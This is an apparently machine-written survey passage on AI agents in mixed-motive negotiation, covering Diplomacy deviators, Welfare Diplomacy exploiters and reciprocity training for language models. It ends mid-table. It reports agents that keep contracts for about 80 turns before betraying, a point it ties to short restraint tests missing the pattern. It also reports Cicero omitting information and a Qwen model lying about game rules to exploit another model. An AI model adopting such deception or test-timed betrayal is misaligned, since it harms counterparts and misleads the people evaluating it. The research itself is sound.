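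*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) extended this line of testing to language-model agents through a public contest. Concordia is a simulator in which agents interact in ordinary language, and its mixed-motive scenarios give them interests that partly conflict. Concordia would suit a direct test of ultimatums better than Melting Pot, because a language-model agent can read that a demand is final and why the other side cannot withdraw it, while a Melting Pot agent has to guess this from how another player moves.

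### When the stranger wants something different

A cook who goes around the kitchen in an unexpected direction gains nothing from a collision. Both cooks are better off as soon as one gives way, and it hardly matters which. But an opponent that commits first gains because the agent gives way. Experience with many conventions and skill levels therefore helps an agent recognize what a stranger is doing, but doesn't teach it when to refuse. Diplomacy agents that keep agreements face strangers whose aims differ more sharply from their own when they meet opponents that break them.

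Adding committed opponents to the training pool helps only if some of them respond to refusal and the scoring counts the benefit of refusing. Suppose an agent meets the same counterpart ten times, and the counterpart locks in a demand for 80 at the start of the first meeting. A fixed counterpart repeats the demand every time, while a selective one offers an even split in every meeting after the agent first refuses.

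| Agent's policy | Total against a fixed counterpart | Total against a selective counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 200 | 200 |
| Always refuse 80 | 0 | 450 |
| Refuse once, then accept | 180 | 450 |

Always refusing beats always accepting when more than 44% of counterparts are selective (450p > 200, where p is the selective share). Refusing once and then accepting beats always accepting when more than about 7% are selective. But if the training algorithm scores each meeting separately, the agent would learn to accept even if every counterpart were selective.

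Melting Pot's opportunists learned for themselves to choose targets that looked likely to yield, which suggests that developers could train selective counterparts instead of scripting them. But refusing just once works only as long as counterparts back down after a single refusal. If an agent is known to refuse only once, a counterpart that repeats its demand once collects 80 in each of the remaining nine meetings.

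## Diplomacy agents that keep agreements, and opponents that break them

Diplomacy is a board game in which players need one another's help but are free to break their promises. Researchers have used it to compare three ways an agent can respond when it loses out to an opponent: carry on as before, stop dealing with that opponent, or give up some of its own prospects to hurt that opponent. They programmed the agents to keep agreements, which is different from training them to hold back from binding demands. But both behaviors work well among cooperative partners, and a less scrupulous opponent can exploit either one.

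### The game

In Diplomacy, seven players compete on a map of Europe. Each starts with three or four military units, and a player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 provinces that contain supply centers. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Units are equally strong, so a unit usually needs another's support to push through resistance. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, give the example of a red unit and a blue unit that both try to enter Paris. Neither gets in by itself, but the red unit does if another red unit nearby supports it.

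A unit can also support another player's unit, which gives players a reason to negotiate before each move. The rules don't require them to keep their promises. Researchers also study no-press Diplomacy, in which players can't exchange messages and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

### How the agents make deals

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, started with agents that could play only the version of the game in which players can't communicate. Each agent had a policy network, which had learned to imitate human games and then improved through reinforcement learning, and a value network, which estimates every player's chance of winning from a given position. The researchers froze both networks and added a procedure for making contracts between two players that restrict what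 they may do on the next turn.

In one version, the only available contract is peace. Under it, neither player may move into a province the other occupies, take a supply center the other owns, or help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both players propose it. An agent decides whether to propose peace by simulating the next turn many times with and without it and averaging the value network's estimates of its chance of winning. It proposes peace if the average is higher with the contract.

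In the other version, a contract specifies every order the two players will give. Each player may propose one contract to each of the others, then picks one from all those it has proposed or received. Two players have a deal if they pick the same contract. A player can also signal that it would accept either its own proposal or its partner's.

The agents rank these contracts by their Nash bargaining score, the product that the Nash bargaining solution maximizes:

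score = max(0, v₁ − b₁) × max(0, v₂ − b₂)

Here v is a player's estimated chance of winning under the contract, and b is the player's chance without it. Suppose two players would each have a 10% chance of winning without a contract.

| Contract | Proposer's chance | Partner's chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 13% | 13% | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Lopsided | 18% | 10.5% | 8 × 0.5 = 4 |
| Harmful to the partner | 20% | 9% | 10 × 0 = 0 |

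The even contract wins, although the lopsided one adds more to the two players' combined chances. The baseline b also has to reflect the deals each player could make with someone else, so the agents simulate those negotiations to estimate each player's best alternative and adjust its baseline accordingly.

Agents that could negotiate contracts won up to 56% more often than otherwise identical silent agents when the contracts were for peace, and up to 2.49 times as often when the contracts specified exact moves. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game.

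However, these agents all used the same networks and the same scoring rule, so they could hardly disagree about what a fair deal was. They could not have the conflict in Kokotajlo's example, where two AIs fight because one uses the Nash solution and the other uses a different standard.

### What breaking a deal earns

Kramár and colleagues then introduced players that could agree to a contract and ignore it. Simple deviators negotiate like everyone else but choose their orders as if they had agreed to nothing. Conditional deviators simulate the next turn on the assumption that their partner will keep the contract. They compare the best orders that would break it with the best that would keep it, and break it whenever doing so looks even slightly better.

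Both kinds of deviator beat the agents that always kept their contracts, and the conditional deviators won two to three times as often as those agents. If one deviator wins three times as often as each of six honest players, it wins a third of all games, and each honest player's share falls from a seventh (14.3%) to a ninth (11.1%).

The honest agents lost partly because they had no memory of being cheated. They would sign a new contract with a player that had broken the last one, so that player could break the new one too, turn after turn.

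### Shunning and sanctioning

The mildest defense that Kramár and colleagues tried was to end negotiations. Binary negotiators make no further contracts with a player that has broken one with them, for the rest of the game. Sanctioning agents go further and change what they are trying to achieve. After a breach, they choose the orders that maximize

V(self) − α × V(deviator)

where V is a player's estimated chance of winning and α is the weight on hurting the deviator. Kramár and colleagues set α to 1. Suppose an agent can expand into open territory, which would give it an 18% chance of winning and the deviator 25%, or attack the deviator, which would leave both with 15%. It would normally expand. After a breach, expanding scores −7 and attacking scores 0, so it attacks, at a cost of 3 percentage points to itself.

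Both kinds of defender play exactly like ordinary negotiators until someone breaks a contract with them, so they still benefit from cooperating with one another. Sanctioning agents also keep honoring their own contracts.

Ending negotiations greatly reduced the conditional deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it, but deviators could still have an advantage when few players were binary negotiators. Sanctioning worked better, and when sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, a deviator won much less often than a sanctioning agent did.

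This protection depends on having several players. Each sanctioning agent responds only to breaches of its own contracts, but a deviator that cheats everyone soon has several players working against it. In a two-party negotiation, the cheated party has to do all the punishing itself.

### Waiting for the right moment

A conditional deviator provokes retaliation early because it breaks contracts for tiny gains. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a learned deviator, which keeps every contract until the immediate gain from a breach rises above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate falls below another. It then becomes a conditional deviator. The ability to retaliate counts as low if even the strongest contract partner is weak, or if that partner is so dominant among the other players that it would probably attack anyway.

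To find the best thresholds, Kramár and colleagues tried a grid of combinations, testing each in more than 40,000 games against six sanctioning agents. The best combinations gave these results.

| | Peace contracts | Exact-move contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
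| Share of those games the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| How much more often it won than a sanctioning agent, over all games | 1.7% | 1.0% |

An advantage of 1.7% is tiny, equivalent to winning about 14.5% of games when each defender wins 14.3%. The deviator won more than half of the games in which it broke a contract, but it had picked games where its opponents were already weak, so it might have won many of them anyway.

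The timing of the deviation is more worrying than the size of the advantage. For about 80 turns, the learned deviator behaves exactly like an agent that always keeps its word, so a partner could not predict the deviation from its record. A short test of restraint could miss the same pattern, since an agent may hold back from threats only while its counterparts are strong enough to retaliate.

### Disarming without a deterrent

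*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) introduces a variant of the game that makes the role of retaliation easier to see. Players no longer compete to be the single winner. Each year, a player earns points equal to its supply centers minus its military units, and the game ends after a fixed number of years. Everyone can do well by disarming, but other players can easily take supply centers from a player without units.

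Mukobi and colleagues proved that universal disarmament can be stable on a simplified map with at least six players. Each player occupies a neutral supply center and disbands all units in an agreed year, and if anyone cheats, the others seize the cheat's centers. All players are better off the earlier they disarm. But the proof fails if they disarm exactly two years before the end, because a cheat can then seize undefended centers too late for the others to retaliate. Learned deviators in the standard game exploited the same weakness by breaking their contracts late.

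The language models that Mukobi and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, didn't retaliate in this way. The models had the rules and instructions but no special training. GPT-4 did best among copies of itself, mostly because the copies disarmed together. Mukobi and colleagues then added an exploiter that played like the GPT-4 agent until the others had ten or fewer units between them, or three years had passed. It then switched to a policy trained for conquest and later disarmed again to collect points.

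Even a single exploiter profited at the others' expense. The models kept disarming next to openly aggressive neighbors and attributing peaceful motives to them. Mukobi and colleagues ran only one game for each choice of exploiters, and the models date from 2023, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, these agents had no rule requiring them to be passive. They cooperated among themselves and gave way when cooperation stopped, much as an agent that had practiced only with accommodating counterparts might.

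### Strangers with other conventions

Kramár and colleagues' deviators and defenders all came from the same networks, so differences in their results reflect how they treated contracts rather than how familiar they were with one another's play. Unfamiliarity alone can greatly lower an agent's score in Diplomacy. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely through self-play, with no human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, where the players have nothing to gain from cooperating, DORA averaged a score of 87% over 26 games against top human players.

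In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues placed one agent among six copies of another. The agents included SearchBot, an earlier agent that had learned from human games, and another that began with human games and continued with self-play. The scores below count a draw as a partial win, and equally good players would each average 14.3%.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
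|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Agent started from human games | 2.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among human-like players, while a human-like player did very badly among six DORAs. Even two versions of DORA, trained the same way from different random starting points, each did badly in games with the other.

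Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to incompatible conventions. Two players who want to attack a third must agree on which unit attacks and which supports, and support counts only if it matches the attack exactly. Each training run can produce a different convention, which works well as long as every player shares it. The six copies shared a convention that the outsider could neither follow nor change, though no player had broken a promise or issued an ultimatum.

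The weakness of DORA, the self-play agent, was less pronounced against human players. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a tournament of 200 games, each with one of several agents and six humans. DORA averaged 13%, close to an equal share, and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Two versions of a new agent, Diplodocus, averaged 27% and 26% and ranked first and third.

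Diplodocus also learned through self-play, but with a penalty for straying from a policy that imitated people. The penalty was heavier for some simulated players than for others, so the agent practiced with both conventional and more calculating opponents. Training a restrained agent in a similar way might help prepare it for ultimatums. Self-play among accommodating agents never produces one, but human records contain many, along with people's responses. The agent would learn those responses whether or not they were wise.

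### From broken promises to ultimatums

A deviator profits because the agent has bound itself for the next turn while the deviator remains free to do as it likes. A committed counterpart does the opposite, giving up its own freedom to exploit the agent's ability to adapt. Tracking broken promises protects against deviators, but a counterpart can lock in a demand for 80 of the 100 units without breaking any promises.

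None of the defenses that Kramár and colleagues tested would start in that case, because the counterpart has not broken a contract. Their negotiators would probably give in. Suppose a player offers only the lopsided contract from the earlier example and rejects any other. The negotiator prefers the even contract, but it signals that it would take either one if both beat its baseline. Since 10.5% is better than 10%, the player should get the lopsided contract. Kramár and colleagues did not report testing such a player.

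The option of dealing with another player protects a negotiator in Diplomacy. If another neighbor offers a deal that would give the negotiator a 13% chance of winning, its baseline rises to about 13% and it no longer finds the lopsided contract acceptable. An agent facing an ultimatum in a two-party negotiation usually has no such alternative.

The sanctioning rule could produce a refusal if an unfair demand, rather than a breach, triggered it. Accepting a demand for 80 of the 100 units would score 20 − 80α, and refusing would score 0. The agent would refuse whenever α was above 0.25, and with α at 1 it would refuse any demand for more than half. Refusing would lose more than punishing a rival does in standard Diplomacy, where there is one prize and any chance of winning that the deviator loses passes to the other players, including the punisher. When an agent refuses a counterpart that is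 really locked in, all 100 units are lost.

It is unclear whether the punishment is credible. Kramár and colleagues programmed the sanctioning agents to punish, so they always did, whereas some language models have since learned to punish through training. An agent free to reconsider might find that punishing does it more harm than good, particularly when many players are breaking contracts.

Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to stable if the agents can themselves break contracts or stop sanctioning, whereas tit-for-tat players in a simple repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can sustain cooperation indefinitely. The researchers suggest that keeping cooperation from eroding might require repeated games against the same opponents or systems for tracking reputation.

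A programmed rule to punish is also a commitment, made before the agent knows whom it will face. It doesn't have to conflict with commitment restraint if the developers or the agent thought it through first. But like the bet in Schelling's house sale, it works only if the other side learns of it in time. The learned deviators' thresholds came from tens of thousands of games against sanctioning agents, and few real counterparts would have that much experience.

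Punishment must also continue when the offender tries to talk the agent out of it. Sanctioning agents keep punishing until the game ends, but language models may not. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) set up a position in which every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win them over. Sincere apologies and lies both worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. One small model, Mistral-Small, played all the other countries, and the experiment measured their stated attitudes rather than their moves. Even so, a player that expects a lie to earn forgiveness has little reason to fear punishment.

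Breaches are also harder to recognize in ordinary language than under a contract that lists permitted moves, where any other move is clearly a breach. Cicero, an agent that Meta built to negotiate with people in Diplomacy, learned not to state false plans. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it sometimes withheld messages or left out information when an honest answer would have put it at a disadvantage. A partner that punishes only broken promises would not punish these omissions.

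## Language models trained to cooperate, then paired with greedy opponents

Language models, unlike the programmed Diplomacy agents, can learn when to cooperate and when to retaliate from the results of their own games. What they learn depends heavily on whose points count as reward. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained some models to cooperate and others to act in their own interest, then paired them. The cooperative models had practiced only with copies of themselves, so they resemble a restrained agent that has met only accommodating counterparts. Their new opponents were greedy but never locked themselves into a demand.

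### Three games

Piche and colleagues used three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with its usual payoffs. Since the game probably appears in language models' training data, they removed its name and called the two moves A and B.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. They simultaneously name the amounts they want. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players can see all the values. At least one kind is worth more to one player than to the other, so their combined score is highest if each item goes to the player who values it more.

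Trust-and-Split has only ten coins to divide, but it adds private information and conversation. Each player receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, never the same as the other's. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, then both name the number of coins they want. They see each other's hands and proposals before the next round, so they discover any lie.

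If the two requests add up to no more than the supply, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise the players share the supply in proportion to their requests. With q items available and requests of pₐ and p_b, player a receives

q × pₐ / max(q, pₐ + p_b)

Suppose Alice holds rock and Bob holds scissors, so each coin is worth 10 to Alice and 1 to Bob. The round could go as follows.

| What happens | Alice asks for | Bob asks for | Alice's points | Bob's points |
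|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest and cooperate | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Both are greedy | 10 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Bob claims to hold paper and Alice believes it | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Bob gets nothing in the cooperative round, but he can expect to have the winning hand about half the time. If one player always cooperates in this way and the other always asks for ten coins, the split rule gives these averages per round.

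| | Other player cooperates | Other player is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| **Player is greedy** | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which greed earns a player only 2.5 points more per round but costs the other player 25.

The split rule also means that clashing demands still produce a deal, whereas in the Nash demand game they leave both players with nothing. An agent that asks for 50 of 100 units when its counterpart is committed to 80 would get 38.5, almost twice the 20 it would get by accepting the demand. Piche and colleagues chose the rule so that the models could learn something from every round, but it also means that an agent gains immediately by standing up to a greedy player, which it would not do by refusing a real ultimatum.

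### Cooperative models meet greedy ones

Piche and colleagues first had each model play against itself and rewarded it for its own points. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families became greedy in the games, even where they had cooperated somewhat at first. In Trust-and-Split, the models told the truth about their hands and then asked for every coin.

The researchers also trained models to maximize the sum of both players' points. The results below are averages over eight training runs of Qwen 2.5, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, playing Trust-and-Split.

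| Pairing | First model's points per round | Second model's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative with cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |

The cooperative models scored within a fraction of a point of the maximum when paired with each other, but lost almost two thirds of that score against greedy models. The greedy models earned barely more than they would have by cooperating, so they gained almost none of what the cooperative models lost.

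Small networks behave similarly. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) trained agents on summed rewards in a negotiation game that uses the same split rule. Those agents did well together but never learned to retaliate, and self-interested agents exploited them. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) paired a purely cooperative agent with a self-interested learner in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3 each and exploiting a cooperator pays 4. The cooperative agent averaged 0.7 and the learner 3.7.

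Most of the drop from 49.9 to 17.5 follows from the reward. When a greedy player has the winning hand, letting it take all ten coins produces 100 points in total, while contesting them produces 55. A model rewarded only for the total should therefore give way. Against an opponent that always asks for everything, the policy that maximizes the total earns 25 points a round, while the opponent earns 52.5. So the cooperative models would have lost about 25 of the 32 points they lost even if they had practiced extensively with greedy opponents.

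The other 7.5 points are a failure by the models' own standard, because the two players' total also fell short, at 68.1 instead of 77.5. The averages imply that the cooperative models received about 3.4 coins when they had the winning hand, although asking for all ten would have secured five. Something in the greedy models' messages or earlier proposals presumably led the cooperative models to ask for less than their hand justified, and this is the part of the loss that looks like partner overfitting.

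An agent that has learned restraint about commitments could still be rewarded only for its own results. It would then have no reason to give coins to a greedy player, so it would probably do better than 17.5 in this game. But the game is also easier than an ultimatum, because the agent loses nothing by asking for more. The result is good evidence that cooperating smoothly with copies of itself doesn't protect an agent from exploitation, but weak evidence about whether restraint would survive a demand that the other side can't withdraw.

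### Rewarding a model for reciprocity

To get cooperation without this weakness, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, the method that Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. It builds on a standard quantity in reinforcement learning, the advantage, which measures how much better a player does after an action than it would on average. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more frequent. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, so that the credit for agent 1's action in round t is

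A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k) × A₁(k)]

A₁(t) is the agent's own advantage in the current round, and A₂(t) is the other player's. The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done so far. The discount γ, which Piche and colleagues set to 0.9 or 0.96, gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the weight of the whole second term.

Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9 and only one earlier round matters. Being generous now lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5 and raises the other player's by 3, while being greedy does the reverse.

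| Agent's advantage last round | Move now | Own advantage now | Second term | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Generous | −0.5 | +4.86 | +4.36 |
| +2 | Greedy | +0.5 | −4.86 | −4.36 |
| −2 | Generous | −0.5 | −4.86 | −5.36 |
| −2 | Greedy | +0.5 | +4.86 | +5.36 |

Training then makes generosity more likely after a good round and greed more likely after a bad one, which is roughly tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues' agents learned this policy in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

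The second term writes tit-for-tat into the reward, and Duque and colleagues derived it by assuming that the opponent tries to maximize its own return and chooses an action more often the more it expects to earn from it. Under these assumptions, an agent can influence the opponent by changing what follows each of the opponent's actions. If the opponent shared last round and the agent rewards it now, sharing becomes more valuable to the opponent, which should then share more often. The agent should therefore help the opponent when the opponent's past actions went well for the agent, and hurt it when they went badly.

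These assumptions do not hold for a counterpart that is really locked in. It can no longer switch to whatever serves it best, so punishing it changes nothing in that encounter. The assumptions are reasonable while a counterpart is still deciding whether to lock in and expects a certain response from this agent. Reciprocity of this kind could therefore deter ultimatums, but it does not help the agent decide how to respond to one it has already received.

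Training language models required two changes. Piche and colleagues estimated advantages by playing several complete games with the same random events and comparing each result with the average of the others. They also kept a buffer of earlier versions of the model and drew the opponent from it in half of the games, so the model would not learn to play only against its latest version.

### Results with three kinds of opponent

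Models trained with Advantage Alignment earned the following in Trust-and-Split.

| Opponent | Advantage Alignment model | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Cooperative model (summed rewards) | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Greedy model (own reward) | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Always asking for all ten coins against a greedy opponent would earn 27.5, so 26.2 leaves little room for improvement. In one sample game, the model made a greedy request in round 7 after its partner had made one, then went back to cooperating in round 9 once the partner cooperated again.

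The pattern was similar in the other games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models cooperated with each other and lost only the first round to a player that always defected. In Split No-Comm, they earned 82.0 against a greedy player, which earned 86.5. A scripted player that always cooperated earned 68.3 against the greedy player, which earned 141.7. With copies of themselves, the models averaged 109.8, about 86% of the maximum.

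Piche and colleagues also prompted an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, explaining what cooperating and defecting meant in each game. The model did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the two games about dividing things. So a developer could not rely on a written instruction alone to produce the behavior, at least with a model of this size.

The reciprocal models outscored cooperative models 44.9 to 37.1 in Trust-and-Split, which suggests some exploitation of partners that don't fight back. The gap may come largely from two of the eight training runs, which failed and produced plainly greedy models. If those two treated cooperators as other greedy models did, the remaining six averaged about 43 and their cooperative partners about 44. In Split No-Comm, where the published averages were 134 to 102.7, the same adjustment still leaves a gap of about 131 to 114,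 so some of the reciprocal models probably did take advantage of cooperators.

That is understandable, because a cooperator that never retaliates gives the model no reason to stop. But it also means that teaching retaliation to protect commitment restraint could produce an agent that stands up to bullies but also mildly bullies everyone else, somewhat like the opportunists in Melting Pot.

### A new model trained to exploit the old one

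Piche and colleagues froze a model and trained a new one, rewarded only for its own points, to play against it. This is a harder test than playing a model that is greedy with everyone, because the new model adapts to the frozen one.

Piche and colleagues first trained the new Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. The Qwen model did poorly at first but began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B after roughly 50 training steps, and the gap between them kept growing. Sometimes, when both players' hands were known, the Qwen model claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In the example they examined, GPT-OSS-120B had reasoned about the arithmetic and had not considered that its partner might be deceiving it. In a single run against OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, the Qwen model also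 began to exploit its opponent, after about 150 steps.

When the frozen opponent was a model trained with Advantage Alignment, the new model learned to cooperate. The opponent retaliated against greed, so the new model earned more by sharing.

The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-OSS-120B, which had no training in Trust-and-Split and could do little reasoning, while its opponent had trained on the game at length. Still, it shows that general ability and cooperative behavior were not enough, and that a 7-billion-parameter model with the right training could resist an opponent that was free to search for weaknesses.

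The exploiting model resembles a selective counterpart, which repeats a demand only while it works. The model learned over many games that greed did not work, but a counterpart that meets the agent once, with its demand already fixed, has no chance to learn this. Locking in a demand would not have helped the exploiting model either, because committing to a large demand gains something only when the other side loses by resisting, and in Trust-and-Split the other side doesn't. If the exploiting model had visibly bound itself to ask for all ten coins every round, the other model's best response would still have been to ask for all ten.

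### The old opponents were not enough

To test whether the models are robust because they practiced against a variety of earlier versions of themselves, Piche and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, with three training runs for each variant. The table shows the average points per round when the resulting models play one another.

| Method | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
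|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No buffer of past opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison between matched games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Buffer, but no second term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the second term, every run became greedy, even with the buffer of past opponents. In Split No-Comm, models with the second term but no buffer also became greedy. In Trust-and-Split, the buffer made no visible difference but the comparison between matched games mattered, probably because private hands and free conversation make individual results so noisy.

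These scores show what the models needed to cooperate with one another, but not which part protected them from greedy outsiders, because a model that has itself become greedy is also hard to exploit.

The choice of training opponents matters. A buffer contains only past versions of the agent, so if the agent is turning greedy, the buffer fills with greedy opponents. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, drew their opponents from outside that history. They trained small sequence models, which predict and choose moves from the record of the game so far, on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating on the first move and after each possible result of the previous round.

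These agents learned to cooperate with a reward based only on their own points. When Weis and colleagues removed the random strategies, the agents fell into mutual defection. The same happened when the agents could see at the start who their opponent was, so variety among opponents seems to have helped by forcing them to infer the opponent's type from its behavior. Weis and colleagues' explanation depends on the fact that agents that adapt in this way can be extorted.

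This suggests training restraint about commitments with added opponents that behave in ways the agent would never develop on its own, including some that lock in demands. The Prisoner's Dilemma result doesn't show what the agent would learn from them, because in that game resisting an exploiter immediately raises the agent's score.

### Failed runs and a failed transfer

Two of the eight models were greedy, which is a high failure rate if a developer plans to train one model and release it. Split No-Comm also had two runs that produced greedy models, and one run in the Prisoner's Dilemma was unstable. Piche and colleagues found that in the poor runs, the probabilities a model used when generating text diverged from those used in training. The updates became unreliable, and the models increasingly failed to follow the required format.

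There may also be a deeper reason. Duque and colleagues proved that the second term vanishes whenever the players are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing its policy alone. They present this as an advantage because the method does not disturb stable outcomes. But mutual greed is also an equilibrium, so the second term does not help a run that settles there to leave.

Tests against greedy opponents alone would not reveal these failures. A reciprocal model and a greedy one both ask for everything when their opponent does, and both score about 27. To tell them apart, a tester has to pair them with cooperators as well. An agent that refuses an ultimatum needs the same test, because it might be holding firm or it might now make ultimatums itself.

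The weight β also caused trouble. The models drifted into greed if it was too small, but the second term could dominate if it was too large. Piche and colleagues found that models could then increase that term by doing badly themselves. The product of two negative numbers is positive, so an agent with a record of losses gains credit whenever the other player loses too. A method for teaching measured retaliation can therefore reward continued mutual harm. The researchers avoided this by using the smallest β that reliably moved the models away from greed, which was 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

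The method also failed to transfer to another family of models. Piche and colleagues used the same prompt and settings to train Olmo 3, an open model of similar size, on Trust-and-Split. All three runs broke down, producing malformed output after about 400 steps. The researchers did not tune the settings for the new model, so better settings might have worked. So far, the positive results apply only to one family of small models playing the game they trained on.

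### Doing without the other side's rewards

Advantage Alignment needs the other player's advantages during training, though not afterward. A developer who trains both players can easily get them, but can't if the opponent belongs to a rival that keeps its goals private. Two methods from late 2026 remove this requirement, but so far only in small networks.

Morri and colleagues' agent learns to predict how the other player will respond to each of its moves. It estimates what the other player gains by applying its own value estimates to that player's position. It then learns a cooperative policy, which aims to maximize its own gain plus the other player's estimated gain, and a hostile policy, which aims to maximize its own gain minus the other player's. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a tally of how far the other player's moves fall short of what a cooperator would have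 done. When the tally passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then returns to the cooperative one.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a self-interested learner that had exploited the purely cooperative agent learned to cooperate with the switching one, and together they earned 5.99 of a possible 6 points. Two self-interested learners together earned only 2. Punishment was less useful in a game where one player has to clean a river so that apples grow for both, because the difficulty there is dividing the work, and punishing a partner does little to solve that. The purely cooperative agent and its self-interested partner earned 18 in total, and the switching agent and its partner earned 16, though results varied so much between runs that the order is uncertain.

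Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, went further and had a network learn the update rule itself. After training, the rule uses only the agent's own experience. The researchers repeatedly trained exploiters to beat the current rule and added them to the population it practiced with. The method had the highest average score in a tournament that included the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Chicken is relevant here because a player who resists an aggressive opponent gets a lower payoff than one who yields. But each exploiter could see the agent's current policy before choosing its own, rather than committing first, so the exploiters were not committed opponents either.

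### Rewards based on moral principles

Developers can also write a moral principle into a model's reward. A utilitarian reward counts the consequences for everyone. In a two-player game, this is the same as training on the sum of the players' points, so it should leave a model open to the same exploitation. A duty-based reward scores the action itself, so its effect depends on which duty it enforces. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, penalizing every defection would teach a model to cooperate with anyone, but penalizing only defection against a partner who has just cooperated would leave it free to retaliate.

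Whether a model applies such lessons in new situations depends on the game it was trained on. *Pedagogical Games* reports that fine-tuning a language model with moral rewards on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive settings. This happened only with repeated public goods games, in which group members decide how much to contribute to a shared benefit, and only when the game's difficulty suited the model's ability. Two-player reciprocity games did not have this effect. Taking harmful actions is different from giving in to threats, but the finding gives reason to doubt that a model that learns tit-for-tat in a coin game will behave sensibly in a real negotiation.

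*CoopEval* (2026) raises the more practical objection that fine-tuning models for cooperation, whether through moral rewards or Advantage Alignment, works only if the companies and users who deploy the models choose to use it. This objection is especially strong for restraint about commitments. Suppose a company's purchasing agent keeps refusing a supplier's final offers and gets no contract. The company bears the loss from every refusal, while much of the benefit goes to other buyers, who face fewer such offers, so the company may well replace the agent with one that accepts them.

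## Agents that adapt to their opponent, and opponents that exploit this

An agent can give in to unfair demands even when its training has worked as intended. Suppose it has learned to recognize how an opponent behaves and choose the best response. If the opponent never withdraws a demand for 80 of the 100 units, the agent will notice this and accept 20. Training with a wider range of partners doesn't fix this, because the cause isn't partner overfitting. An opponent that also learns may discover that the agent always adapts, and then stop adapting to the agent.

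### Learning who swerves

In Chicken, two ordinary learners can end up with one exploiting the other. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) used payoffs of 30 each if both drivers swerve, 40 for going straight and 0 for swerving if only one swerves, and −30 each if they crash. Each agent could predict how the other would act against it, and after every round it adjusted its behavior to raise its own payoff. One agent learned to always go straight and the other to always swerve, with small differences in their starting settings determining which agent took which role.

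With these payoffs, swerving is the better choice once the other driver goes straight more than a quarter of the time. An agent that starts out bolder therefore makes the other more cautious, and that caution further increases the reward for boldness.

Hutter also tested agents that take the opponent's learning into account. One method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), estimates how the opponent will adjust to the agent's behavior and favors behavior that steers this adjustment to the agent's benefit. A look-ahead setting controls the size of the estimated adjustment. A setting of 1 matches the opponent's actual step size, and higher settings amount to looking several steps ahead. These are some of the average payoffs after 1,000 rounds of learning.

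| Look-ahead of the two agents | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
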